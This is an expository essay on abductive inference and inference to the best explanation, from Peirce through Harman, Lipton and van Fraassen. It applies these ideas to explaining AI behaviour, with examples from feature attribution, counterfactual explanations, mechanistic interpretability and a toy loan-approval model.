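# Abductive inference and the explanation of AI behaviour

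## Why AI behaviour needs explaining, and what is offered as an explanation

Abduction is reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it, as when a mechanic hears a knocking engine and suspects a worn bearing. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) distinguished it from deduction and induction. Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Abduction is relevant to XAI whenever someone sees an AI system do something odd and wants to know why. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed what philosophy and psychology have to offer XAI, and described the mental side of explaining as abduction, in which a person notices an event, thinks of possible causes and settles on one. Two further questions are how well that description fits the explaining of AI and whether the outputs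 of XAI tools count as explanations.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of someone who walks into a shared kitchen one morning and finds a plate covered in breadcrumbs, some butter, a jar of jam and an empty milk carton. They naturally conclude that a house-mate made a snack in the night and was too tired to clear up. The evidence doesn't prove this, since a burglar might have stopped to eat, or a house-mate might have laid everything out as a hoax. But both of those stories seem contrived, while the snack would easily account for the whole scene. The inference is abductive because it relies on the idea that the snack would explain the mess.

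The same table can illustrate the other two forms of inference, deduction and induction. If the house had only one carton of milk and that carton is empty, it follows by deduction that the house has no milk. The conclusion must be true if the premises are. If the table has looked like this on nine of the last ten Saturdays, expecting the same next Saturday is induction. It relies on an observed frequency and requires no idea of who makes the mess or why.

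Induction and abduction both go beyond their premises, so they can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they differ in that abduction appeals to what would explain the evidence, while induction appeals only to frequencies or statistics. New information can also overturn an abductive conclusion, even if all the old information remains true. For example, a forced back door would make the burglar a much better explanation for the crumbs.

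Philosophers use the word "abduction" both for thinking up a hypothesis and for accepting one because it explains the evidence better than its available rivals. Accepting a hypothesis for this reason is also called "inference to the best explanation".

### Why a trained model can puzzle its makers

A programmer who gets a strange result from an ordinary program can usually trace it to a line that somebody wrote. Most current AI is based on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers that nobody wrote. A network is a large mathematical function made of simple units, called neurons, and connections between them, each of which has a number called its weight. Engineers choose the arrangement, then write and run a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs on a set of examples come closer to the right ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their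 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) draws on computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between models that are black boxes because a company keeps them private and models that are too complex for anyone to understand. A bank's customer may face both obstacles, while the bank's engineers face only the complexity. The engineers can print every weight and, for any given input, work through the arithmetic to deduce the output. The resulting calculation is correct but enormous, and it doesn't give them an idea of what made the difference that a person could hold in mind. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026), a philosophical treatment of black-box algorithms, likewise argues that seeing all the calculations need not bring any understanding of them.

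Barez and colleagues report that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. No single label fits such a neuron. Labelling would be easier if each neuron stood for one thing. A researcher could label a neuron "blue", for example, if it were active at the word "blue" and quiet otherwise, and if forcing its activity up or down moved the output towards or away from blue things.

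In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish two kinds of opacity. Prediction opacity is not knowing which patterns in the world a trained network has encoded. Learning opacity is not understanding how training produced the network's weights, and it can persist even for designers with full access to the process. Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to properties of training such as its sensitivity to the starting weights and to the data. They conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because engineers could not remove these properties without changing how networks learn.

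OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a first-hand account by makers in this position. The company's models had started to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors without being asked to. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A later analysis found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the chatbot, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". A general internet fashion would have spread more evenly, so the investigators suspected the training. They compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs that did not, and found that in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to favour outputs with those words. The habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the Nerdy setting,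 which suggested that training for that personality had affected the models' other answers too.

This looks much like abduction. The investigators began with a surprising fact, formed a hypothesis that would account for it, considered a rival, and looked for data that could decide between the two. Although they had the model's weights throughout, the explanation they reached concerns the history of its training and doesn't describe the calculation behind any particular goblin.

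### Four kinds of explanation

A *feature attribution* is a score for how much each input contributed to an output. The inputs are the entries on the form for a loan decision and the pixels for a photograph. Pixel scores usually appear as a heat map over the picture. The two dominant methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour on cases close to the one being explained. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes how SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory. SHAP treats the inputs like team members who must share out a prize. Barez and colleagues consider such scores useful for debugging and first checks. But the scores don't show how the model gets from the inputs to the output, and different methods can produce substantially different scores for the same prediction.

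A *counterfactual explanation* is a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the idea for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank turns down a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. Their definition keeps all other inputs the same, and an ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and they argued that none of this requires an account of the model's internal logic. Several counterfactuals can be true of one decision, and the smallest change is not always the most helpful to hear about, since people can change some facts about themselves much more easily than others.

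*Mechanistic interpretability* explains a network's behaviour by finding causal mechanisms inside it. Researchers look for internal activity that represents something, then alter it to see whether the output changes accordingly. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked one of the company's Claude models for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an intermediate step in the model that represented Texas. When they replaced the Texas concepts with California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using that step. The method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and a person needed several hours to make sense of what it showed for a prompt of a few dozen words. Barez and colleagues, writing in late 2026, still call mechanistic analysis costly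 and often incomplete.

People can also ask a language model, a network that produces text, for its reasons. The model may write out reasoning before its answer, which is called its *chain of thought*, or give reasons afterwards. Reasons given afterwards come from a separate computation that starts with the answer already in place and, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out, need not involve whatever drove the decision. In a small example found by Anthropic, a model added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one for the rough size and one for the last digit, but described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A chain of thought may also fail to show what drove the answer, even though it comes first, because the answer often stays the same when experimenters cut the chain short or put errors into it, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

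### Three questions in one "why"

Someone who asks "Why did it do that?" about an AI system may want to know what caused this particular output, how the system works in general, or whether the output is right. People, including researchers, switch between these questions without noticing.

Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a widely used guide, separates methods that can explain individual predictions, such as LIME and the Shapley values behind SHAP, from those that describe how a model's inputs and predictions are related overall. Someone may know that income usually matters most in a lender's model without knowing why the model rejected a particular application. Researchers don't use the terms for these two kinds of explanation consistently. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020), in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*,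 use "interpretability" for the reading of a model and "explainability" for the reasons behind a prediction, while Miller treats the two words as equivalent.

Even the question about causes is ambiguous. Miller, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, notes that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and for no purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them to roll. OpenAI's goblins likewise had a cause but no purpose. They came from a reward that did have a purpose, since its designers meant it to encourage a playful style.

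Showing that an output is right requires a justification, which, in the definition Miller adopts, explains why a decision is good but does not necessarily describe the process that produced it. A sound argument for a decision may have played no part in causing it, and a correct answer may have come from a faulty process. Justifications are most likely to be confused with causes when a system states its reasons, because a paragraph defending an answer reads like a report of how the answer was produced.

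Researchers in XAI probably disagree in part because they expect different types of explanation. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over whether neural networks can be explained to these differing expectations. Existing tools can give some sort of answer about which inputs mattered, but they mostly can't satisfy a person who wants to know how the network used them.

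### A toy lending model

A very small model makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a bank's model takes three inputs: income (high or low), debt (high or low) and job (permanent or temporary). It approves a loan if and only if income is high and either debt is low or the job is permanent. The model refuses an applicant with a low income, high debt and a temporary job.

The refusal has two causes, each sufficient on its own. Low income would produce it whatever the debt and the job, and high debt together with a temporary job would produce it whatever the income.

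Anyone who knows the rule can deduce the refusal. A clerk who has seen only past decisions might notice that low earners never get loans, and predict by induction that the next one will not either. The applicant knows neither the rule nor the past decisions, and can only infer by abduction that perhaps the bank does not lend to people in temporary work. This would explain the refusal, but it is false, because the bank lends to temporary workers with a high income and low debt.

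A feature attribution would give the applicant three scores for how much income, debt and the job each contributed to the rejection. Income would probably have the largest score. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because three separate scores do not show that low debt and a permanent job are substitutes, so an applicant with a high income needs only one of them.

A counterfactual explanation might read: "With a high income and a permanent job, you would have got the loan." The applicant would also have got the loan with a high income and low debt. No single change is enough, so an applicant who reapplies with only better pay would be refused again.

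An account of the mechanism depends on how the programmers built the system. One program could check income first, find it low and stop. Another could check debt and the job first, find that both fail and stop without reading the income. The two programs make the same decision about every possible applicant, but low income caused this refusal in the first program, while high debt and the temporary job caused it in the second. Attributions and counterfactuals that rest only on inputs and outputs would be the same for both. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that networks with identical behaviour can perform radically different computations.

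The toy model cannot state a reason because it doesn't produce text, so suppose the bank instead gives the decision to a language model whose decisions fit the same rule. If asked why it refused the applicant, the language model might write that temporary work makes repayment uncertain. That is a sensible reason, and the applicant does have a temporary job. But a permanent job alone would not have changed the outcome, and whether the job had anything to do with this refusal depends on the model's internal computation.

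If the applicant was asking whether the decision was fair, even the complete rule would not answer the question. It would explain how the model works in general, but not whether this person would have repaid or whether a bank should count a temporary job against anyone. Those questions are about borrowers and lending, and the evidence for them lies outside the model.

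## Abduction as forming a hypothesis: Peirce

The refused applicant's guess about temporary work is an abduction in the sense of thinking up a hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the older of the word's two senses. It comes from Peirce, who worked on abduction for about fifty years and changed his mind more than once. His two best-known formulations date from 1878 and 1903.

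### The white beans

In *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878), Peirce imagines entering a room with several bags of beans and a handful of white beans on a table. He finds that one of the bags contains only white beans, and he guesses that the handful came from it. He called this kind of inference "hypothesis", and later "abduction" or "retroduction".

Peirce defined abduction by rearranging a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. His example has three statements: every bean in the bag is white (the rule), this handful came from the bag (the case), and this handful is white (the result). Each form of inference takes two of these statements as premises and concludes the third.

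| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and case | Result |
| Induction | Case and result | Rule |
| Abduction | Rule and result | Case |

Peirce's guess about the handful could be wrong, because white beans could also have come from a mixed bag, or from outside the room.

Peirce's other examples are less artificial. In a Turkish port he once met a man on horseback, with four horsemen holding a canopy over his head. He could think of nobody but the governor of the province who would receive such an honour, so he inferred that the man was the governor. Fossil fish found far inland similarly suggest that the sea once covered the land. Induction from the fossils would only lead us to expect more like them, whereas the hypothesis introduces a sea that nobody has observed. Peirce thought induction much stronger than hypothesis, and wrote that a hypothesis often inclines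 us so slightly towards its conclusion that we only surmise it.

Peirce later grew dissatisfied with this account. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he said that the definition by syllogism conveys little about abduction except to people who have studied syllogisms very deeply. Paavola (2004) reports in *Abduction through Grammar, Critic, and Methodeutic* that Peirce also came to think he had confused abduction with induction. In some of his earlier examples, Peirce had given the conclusions a probability, but he later held that an abduction merely suggests that something may be so.

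### The schema of 1903

Peirce gave the formulation that most philosophers now quote in a Harvard lecture of 1903, in the part known as *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

A fact is surprising only to someone who expected something else. A loan refusal may surprise an applicant but not a clerk who has seen the bank refuse every low earner. Peirce explained in *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903) that we meet each new event with expectations, and that an event which fulfils them teaches us nothing new. A surprise disturbs our habits of thinking, and we then want an idea that connects the strange fact with the rest of our experience.

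The second line states how the hypothesis would explain the fact. Bellucci and Pietarinen (2020), in *Peirce on the Justification of Abduction*, take this line to mean that C would follow necessarily from A. But Mohammadian, in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, quotes a passage from 1901 in which Peirce requires only that an explanation make the facts very probable. The schema still resembles the bean example. Paavola (2005), in *Peircean abduction*, matches C to the result, the conditional to the rule and A to the case.

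The conclusion of Peirce's schema is very weak, since it gives only a reason to suspect that a hypothesis is true. Woods stresses in *Abduction and Inference to the Best Explanation* that such a reason is neither evidence for the hypothesis nor a reason to believe it. In Woods's example, Fred comes home one December afternoon and finds his back door wide open. He may have forgotten to shut it, his wife may have come home early, his son may be paying a surprise visit, or a burglar may have broken in. Any of these would make the open door a matter of course, so the schema gives Fred a reason to suspect each of them. He doesn't know which is true, but his suspicion of a burglar is a good enough reason to call the police before he goes in.

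In a 1905 letter that Bellucci and Pietarinen quote, Peirce suggested that the conclusion should instead take the form "It is to be inquired whether A is not true." He added that the question should be worth some expense to answer.

Peirce considered abduction logical despite this weakness. In the Harvard lecture he calls an argument valid if it gives its conclusion the kind of support it claims to give. An abduction claims to give very little support, so it can be good reasoning even when the hypothesis is false. Woods illustrates this with two proposed planets. In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently proposed an unseen planet to account for irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers then found Neptune. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, because Mercury's orbit differed from the Newtonian prediction by 43 arcseconds per century. The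 reasoning had the same form, but nobody reliably observed Vulcan, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without it.

### From suspicion to test

The later Peirce treated abduction, deduction and induction as successive stages of an inquiry. In Bellucci and Pietarinen's account, the investigator uses abduction to propose a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact, deduction to work out what else would have to be true if the hypothesis were, and induction to check a sample of these predictions. If they hold, the investigator infers that the unchecked predictions hold too, and gains some confidence in the hypothesis. Induction here covers more than counting white beans, but it is still reasoning from a sample to a whole. XAI researchers have since drawn a five-step model of explaining from Peirce's work.

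The surprising fact alone cannot test the hypothesis, because the investigator chose the hypothesis to fit it. In 1878 Peirce had already set out rules to keep the test from being too easy. The investigator should state the hypothesis as a question before making the observations that will test it, should not test only the kind of prediction for which the hypothesis is known to hold, and should record failures as honestly as successes.

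OpenAI's goblin investigation followed roughly this course, with the audit of the training rewards as the test.

### Which hypothesis to test first

Testing hypotheses takes money and time. In the 1901 passage *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, Peirce observed that disproving a single hypothesis can take the working lives of several able people, and that the number of possible hypotheses in physics is sometimes infinite. He concluded that an investigator needs what he called an economy of research.

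In *Lowell Lecture VIII*, Peirce advises testing a hypothesis that takes two or three days before one that takes a month, even if the quick one looks a good deal less likely. This can save time. Suppose the quick test takes 3 days and the slow one 30, the quick hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true and the slow one 60%, and at most one of them is true. An investigator who starts with the quick test and stops on success will need 3 + 0.8 × 30 = 27 days on average. Starting with the slow test takes 30 + 0.4 × 3 = 31.2 days. In general, it is better to start with the hypothesis that has the higher probability of being true per day of testing. Peirce would have put little trust in the percentages, because he thought such likelihoods were mostly subjective except in extreme cases, such as a man who says he can turn lead into gold.

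Paavola (2004) lists three other considerations that Peirce named in 1901: caution, breadth and "incomplexity". Caution means breaking a problem up so that each test rules out as many possibilities as it can, as in the game of twenty questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining possibilities can single out one item from more than a million. Breadth means preferring a hypothesis that would apply to many phenomena. Incomplexity means trying a simple hypothesis first, even if a complicated one may be nearer the truth, when testing the simple one would reveal more about what to try next.

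Mohammadian illustrates the economy of research with the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson. In 1964 and 1965 their antenna picked up a faint noise even when they pointed it at empty sky. The source might have been New York City, pigeons nesting in the antenna, or the remains of a nuclear test. New York was the best source to test first, because they only had to turn the antenna towards the city. To test the other two, they had to evict the pigeons and clean the antenna, and observe for a long time to see whether noise from a nuclear test faded. None of these explained the noise, which turned out to be radiation left over from the Big Bang.

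Peirce told his Lowell audience that abduction "commits us to nothing" and only places a hypothesis on the list of cases to be tried. On this view, choosing to test a hypothesis first does not make it more credible, so its simplicity can be a reason to test it early without being evidence that it is true.

### Frankfurt's objection

Peirce also claimed that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces a new idea. In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that the 1903 schema cannot show how this happens. The hypothesis A already appears in the second line, so somebody must have thought of it before drawing the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* endorses this point. Peirce came close to making it himself when he said, immediately after stating the schema, that nobody can infer A by abduction until its whole content is present in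 the premise.

Douglas Anderson replies that A may enter the premise and the conclusion at the same moment, in which case it comes first only logically. Mohammadian grants this possibility but notes that A could still have occurred to someone earlier. The more serious difficulty, which Mohammadian credits to Michael Hoffmann, is that the schema does not show how anyone arrives at A. For example, it relates universal gravitation to a falling apple without explaining how Newton thought of gravitation.

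One response is to read the schema as a test of whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing. Frankfurt considered and rejected this reading because infinitely many hypotheses could account for any given fact, and all of them would pass the test. In an example Mohammadian adapts from Peter Achinstein, a promise of a million dollars for writing a paper would account for why someone wrote it, but that gives nobody a reason to investigate whether anyone made the promise.

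The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that Frankfurt asks too little of an explanation. He assumes that a hypothesis accounts for a fact if the fact follows from it, and few philosophers of science now think this is enough. If "a matter of course" means that A would explain C satisfactorily, perhaps only a handful of hypotheses would pass. This stricter reading helps, but the million dollars would still explain the writing of the paper quite well. The schema also leaves out the cost of testing, which Peirce considered decisive. It works better as a minimum requirement, and Peirce introduced it as one when he said that nobody can admit a hypothesis, even as a hypothesis, unless it would account for at least some of the facts.

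### The guessing instinct

Peirce thought that hypotheses come from instinct. A physicist who gets a strange result could in principle attribute it to the positions of the planets, or to a mystical word spoken by the dowager empress of China. There are trillions of such possibilities, yet Peirce thought that physicists come close to the right one within a dozen guesses. He compared this ability to a chick's instinct to peck, and suggested that human minds guess well about nature because they developed under its laws. He believed the instinct was wrong more than half the time, but still far more accurate than chance.

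This belief is itself an abduction. Bellucci and Pietarinen accept that this makes Peirce's defence of abduction circular, but argue that the circularity is harmless because he went on to test the belief against the history of science. That history favours successful guesses, however, since many bad ones leave no record. Peirce also thought the instinct weakened as science moved away from the things our ancestors had to deal with, such as tools, food and other people, towards atoms and the cosmos. The inside of a neural network is at least as remote from ancestral life, so by his argument researchers should not put much trust in their first guesses about it.

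Another difficulty is that Peirce defined reasoning as deliberate and self-controlled, and an instinctive guess is neither. Paavola (2005) recommends clearly distinguishing the instinct from the inference. Mohammadian treats them as two phases of one process, in which instinct supplies a few hypotheses and the investigator then ranks them by rule. Even a deduction has an involuntary moment, when a person cannot help seeing that the conclusion follows. Mohammadian's reading fits much of what Peirce wrote, but it succeeds partly by treating the schema as marginal to Peirce's mature theory, so Frankfurt's point about the schema stands.

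### Generating, pursuing and accepting

Much of this dispute comes from using the word "abduction" for three activities. Generating a hypothesis is thinking of it, pursuing it is working to find out whether it is true, and accepting it is believing it. A reason for one need not be a reason for another. If a hypothesis is easy to test, that is a good reason to pursue it but no reason to accept it, and a hypothesis that first came to someone in a dream may later deserve acceptance. Peirce's abduction covers generating and pursuing hypotheses, and he left accepting them to induction. Inference to the best explanation also gives explanation a role in acceptance.

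The refused loan applicant can go through all three. Suppose the applicant has never missed a payment and expected to get the loan. The 1903 schema then gives:

1. The bank has refused the loan, which is surprising.
2. If the bank did not lend to people in temporary work, the refusal would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that the bank does not lend to people in temporary work.

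The idea may have come from a friend's remark or from the applicant's own worries about the job, but the three lines don't depend on its source. The hypothesis is false, but the applicant has still reasoned properly, since the conclusion is only a suspicion. The same three lines would equally support suspecting low income or high debt.

If the hypothesis is right, no temporary worker has a loan from this bank. The applicant could look for a permanent job and apply again, but that might take months and would not test the hypothesis. The model would refuse again because of the applicant's low income, and refusing a permanent worker is compatible with a ban on temporary ones. Asking colleagues would take an afternoon. If one of them has a temporary job and a loan from the bank, the hypothesis is false and the applicant can test another.

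The next hypothesis might be that the bank does not lend to people with low incomes. This is true of the model, so it would pass any number of honest tests, and the applicant would eventually be right to accept it. But the applicant would still not know that their high debt and temporary job together also caused the refusal.

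## Inference to the best explanation

Peirce thought that explaining a surprising fact makes a hypothesis worth testing, and that only the test can make it believable. Many later philosophers think that explaining the facts well is itself a reason to believe a hypothesis. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, illustrates this with smoking. Lung cancer is more common among smokers than among non-smokers. This could be a coincidence, and the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that the cancer might come first and cause an irritation that leads people to smoke. Most scientists concluded instead that smoking causes lung cancer, which would explain the difference much better. They accepted this hypothesis as true rather than merely worth testing.

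### Harman's rule

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman named this kind of reasoning "inference to the best explanation" (IBE) in 1965. In the passage that Dellsén quotes, one infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it "would provide a 'better' explanation for the evidence than would any other hypothesis". Harman expected "better" to depend on which hypothesis is simpler, is more plausible, explains more and is less ad hoc (made up to fit the facts). He admitted that these considerations needed further analysis, but did not attempt it.

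Cabrera, in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, gives a four-line version by John and Susan Josephson (1994). Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. D is a collection of data.
2. H would explain D if it were true.
3. No other hypothesis can explain D as well as H does.
4. So H is probably true.

The third line is meant to decide between competing explanations. Peirce's schema has no such line, so it gave Fred a reason to suspect that each explanation for his open door was true.

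Harman's rule also doesn't require the best explanation to make the fact a matter of course. A geological theory might give only a 0.1% chance of an earthquake in a certain city next week. If the earthquake happens and every other theory put the chance below 0.00001%, the first theory still explains it best.

The Josephsons adapted their schema from William Lycan, whose version concludes that H is true, not just probably true. Lycan also restricts the starting facts to those that need an explanation, and Cabrera defends this restriction. For example, any particular person is very unlikely to win a lottery, but somebody has to win, so a hypothesis deserves no credit for explaining why this person won. Philosophers have not found a general test for which facts need explaining. Lycan's third line covers only the available competing hypotheses. The Josephsons' wording also covers hypotheses that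 nobody has thought of, so nobody can check that it holds.

### The likeliest and the loveliest explanation

Peter Lipton gave the most influential account of IBE since Harman's in a 1991 book, which he revised in 2004. He divided the inference into two stages. People first generate a short list of plausible explanations, and then choose the best one. Their sense of what would make a good explanation guides them at both stages. In Cabrera's example, a man notices that a bottle of beer is missing from his refrigerator and infers that his wife drank it. Thirsty aliens would also explain the missing bottle, but most people would never put them on the list.

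Lipton also pointed out that the "best" explanation could mean the likeliest, which is the most probable given the evidence, or the loveliest, which would give the most understanding if it were true. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power is very likely but gives hardly any understanding. A conspiracy theory that connects dozens of puzzling events would give a lot of understanding if it were true, but it is usually very unlikely.

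Lipton argued that inference to the best explanation (IBE) should mean inferring the loveliest explanation. Norton (2021) explains in *The Material Theory of Induction* that the alternative, inferring the likeliest explanation, is circular. People use IBE to find out which hypothesis is most likely to be true, so advising them to pick the likeliest doesn't help. They might be able to judge loveliness first and then use it as a guide to likeliness.

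It isn't clear how to judge loveliness, however. Dellsén reports an example from Katrina Elliott about why we can see very distant stars. Most scientists would say that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so the light has had time to reach us. A creationist might say that the universe is under 10,000 years old and that light used to travel much faster. Elliott argues that either hypothesis, if true, would leave no mystery about why the stars are visible, so they are equally lovely, although the first is far more plausible. Lipton could reply that the slowing of light would itself be a mystery. But he says little about what makes one hypothesis give more understanding than another, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

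### Whether IBE is abduction

Harman thought inference to the best explanation corresponded roughly to what earlier writers had called abduction, and many philosophers now use the two terms interchangeably. This usage has some basis in Peirce, who also started from a fact and required the hypothesis to explain it.

Other philosophers object that Peirce meant something different by abduction. Cabrera agrees, because Peirce's schema doesn't compare rival hypotheses and supports only a suspicion that a hypothesis is true. Gerhard Minnameier holds that abduction is used to generate theories and IBE to evaluate them, while Daniel McKaughan thinks Peirce's abduction concerns which theories are worth pursuing.

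The critics are right about Peirce's 1903 schema, but his earlier inference that the man under the canopy was the governor looks very like IBE, since he accepted the only explanation he could think of. The first stage of Lipton's account is also close to Peirce's later abduction. It therefore makes sense to use "abduction" broadly, for both forming and choosing hypotheses, as long as nobody mistakes a reason to test a hypothesis for a reason to believe it.

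### Explanatory virtues

Most supporters of IBE judge explanations by explanatory virtues, which are features that count in an explanation's favour. Dellsén discusses five of the most common.

| Virtue | A hypothesis has more of it if it |
|---|---|
| Scope | would explain more facts, or more kinds of fact |
| Parsimony | assumes fewer new things, or fewer new kinds of thing |
| Unification | connects facts that had seemed unrelated |
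| Plausibility | fits better with what people already know |
| Analogy | is more like explanations that people already accept |

The explanation that a housemate had a midnight snack in the shared kitchen is parsimonious and plausible. It involves only people known to live in the house, whereas the burglar explanation requires an extra person who somehow got in.

Other lists include precision, elegance, testability and fruitfulness for further research. Philosophers also use the same names for different things. Cabrera notes that Paul Thagard uses "consilience" to mean explaining many kinds of fact, while Stathis Psillos uses it to mean fitting with background knowledge. "Simplicity" can mean parsimony, needing few extra assumptions to account for the data, or being easy to state.

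Some virtues have little to do with truth. If a theory is easy to test, people can check it more quickly, but this doesn't make it more likely to be true. Philosophers call such virtues *pragmatic*, and call a virtue *epistemic* if it is some sign of truth. Peirce's advice to test simple hypotheses early treats simplicity as pragmatic. IBE depends on at least some of the virtues being epistemic.

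The virtues can also conflict. A theory may need extra assumptions to explain more facts, gaining scope but losing simplicity. Norton complains that without a way to trade one virtue against another, IBE gives no definite answer in such cases. Samir Okasha has argued that scientists need to know how much better a theory does on each virtue, not just which theory does better. If one theory is simpler and its rival has more scope, those two rankings alone can't show which is the better explanation.

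### Are good explanations more likely to be true?

Lipton named one worry about IBE "Voltaire's objection", after the novelist who mocked the idea that we live in the best of all possible worlds. Even if everyone agreed on which explanation was loveliest, we would still need a reason to think it was true. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, the best-known critic of IBE, thinks simplicity, scope and similar virtues give us reasons to use a theory but no reason to believe it.

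One reply appeals to the history of science. In the nineteenth century William Whewell claimed that no theory that brought together very different kinds of fact had ever turned out to be false. One of his main examples was Newton's theory of gravity, which Einstein's theory later replaced. The weaker claim that such theories succeed more often than others might still be true. But Cabrera reports Elliott Sober's warning that people remember the unifying theories that worked and forget the many that scientists abandoned. Cabrera knows of no study that has counted both.

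Taking the virtues one at a time is more promising. Plausibility is the easiest, because fitting badly with what we know makes a hypothesis improbable.

There is also a good argument for scope, which Dellsén illustrates with Darwin. Natural selection would explain why regions separated by oceans have different species, and also why a human hand and a bat's wing have similar bones. Suppose a rival theory says that God made separate species to suit each region. This would explain the geography but gives no particular reason to expect the similar bones. As an invented example, suppose the two theories start out equally probable and each gives the geographical facts a probability of 0.8. If natural selection then gives the similar bones a probability of 0.8 and the rival gives them 0.1, natural selection ends up eight times as probable as the rival. The argument depends on the two kinds of fact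 being unrelated. If the geography alone gave reason to expect similar bones, both theories would make the bones probable, and explaining them would do little to favour natural selection.

The assumption that the theories start out equal also matters. Van Fraassen objects that a more explanatory theory has to say more about the world, and so has more ways of being false. This is true if one theory consists of another plus some additions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that rival theories are rarely related like this. For example, most physicists consider Einstein's special relativity a better explanation than Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether, which makes the same predictions, but it is unclear in what sense relativity has more ways of being false.

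Parsimony is less reliable. A theory must be at least as probable as the same theory with an extra assumption, but rival theories usually each assume something that the other does not. Scientists don't always prefer the sparser theory either. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, thought that preferring parsimony could be dangerous in biology. The physicist Paul Dirac thought it would be surprising if no magnets with a single pole existed, since quantum mechanics allowed them. Dellsén concludes that whether parsimony is a sign of truth depends on what is already known about the subject.

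Norton goes further and argues that background facts provide all the support for such inferences, and that explanation adds none. He disputes Lipton's main example, Ignaz Semmelweis's research on childbed fever in Vienna in the 1840s. More women died of the fever in one division of a maternity hospital than in the other. Semmelweis checked one difference after another, and eventually suspected that doctors were bringing material from corpses on their hands, since only the doctors in the worse division came to deliveries from autopsies. He made them disinfect their hands, and the extra deaths stopped. Norton points out that Semmelweis found the cause by changing one thing and seeing what happened, and did not need to judge which explanation was loveliest. This fairly describes how Semmelweis confirmed his idea, but the two divisions must have differed in countless ways, and he needed some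 sense of what could explain a fever to decide which differences to check.

### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen's most famous objection, published in 1989, is that IBE can select only from the hypotheses somebody has thought of, and the best of these may be "the best of a bad lot". If they are all false, even a perfect judge of explanations will choose a false one. This objection would apply even if good explanations were usually true.

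This happened in the nineteenth century, when Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a different theory of heredity. According to Dellsén, all three were false, and arguably none explained heredity as well as the chromosome theory, which nobody formulated until the early twentieth century.

A quick fix is to add "none of the above" to the list of candidate explanations, so that something on it must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this because "none of the above" makes no definite predictions. Even when true, it would rank very low as an explanation, if anyone could rank it at all.

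Lipton's more ambitious reply was that scientists need mostly true background theories to compare hypotheses reliably. They got those theories by earlier uses of IBE, he argued, so they must be good at thinking of true theories as well as at comparing them. Dellsén answers that someone can reason well from false assumptions. Geologists at first rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents drift, partly because the physics of the Earth that they accepted seemed to rule it out. They ranked the theories sensibly given what they believed, but preferred the wrong one.

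Cabrera is less troubled, because every method that goes beyond its premises will fail if the background beliefs are bad enough. This is true, so the objection is not a reason to prefer some other method. But it doesn't show that the truth is on any particular list.

Other philosophers have weakened the rule. Theo Kuipers would conclude only that the best available explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals, and Dellsén has argued that in many cases we should conclude only that it is more probable than they are. These weaker conclusions are often enough for deciding what to investigate next, but not for climate policy, which depends on human activity being a cause of global warming and not just the best explanation so far.

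Alan Musgrave and Lipton required that the best explanation also be good enough. Nobody has said exactly how good that is, and the scientists who accepted theories that later proved false presumably thought them good enough at the time. Dellsén proposes that a hypothesis can become good enough gradually, as evidence for it builds up and repeated attempts to find a better explanation fail. This is probably the best of the replies, because it addresses the step Norton calls fragile, from "better than the others we considered" to "best". Failed attempts are some evidence that no better explanation exists, though how much depends on who was looking and how hard.

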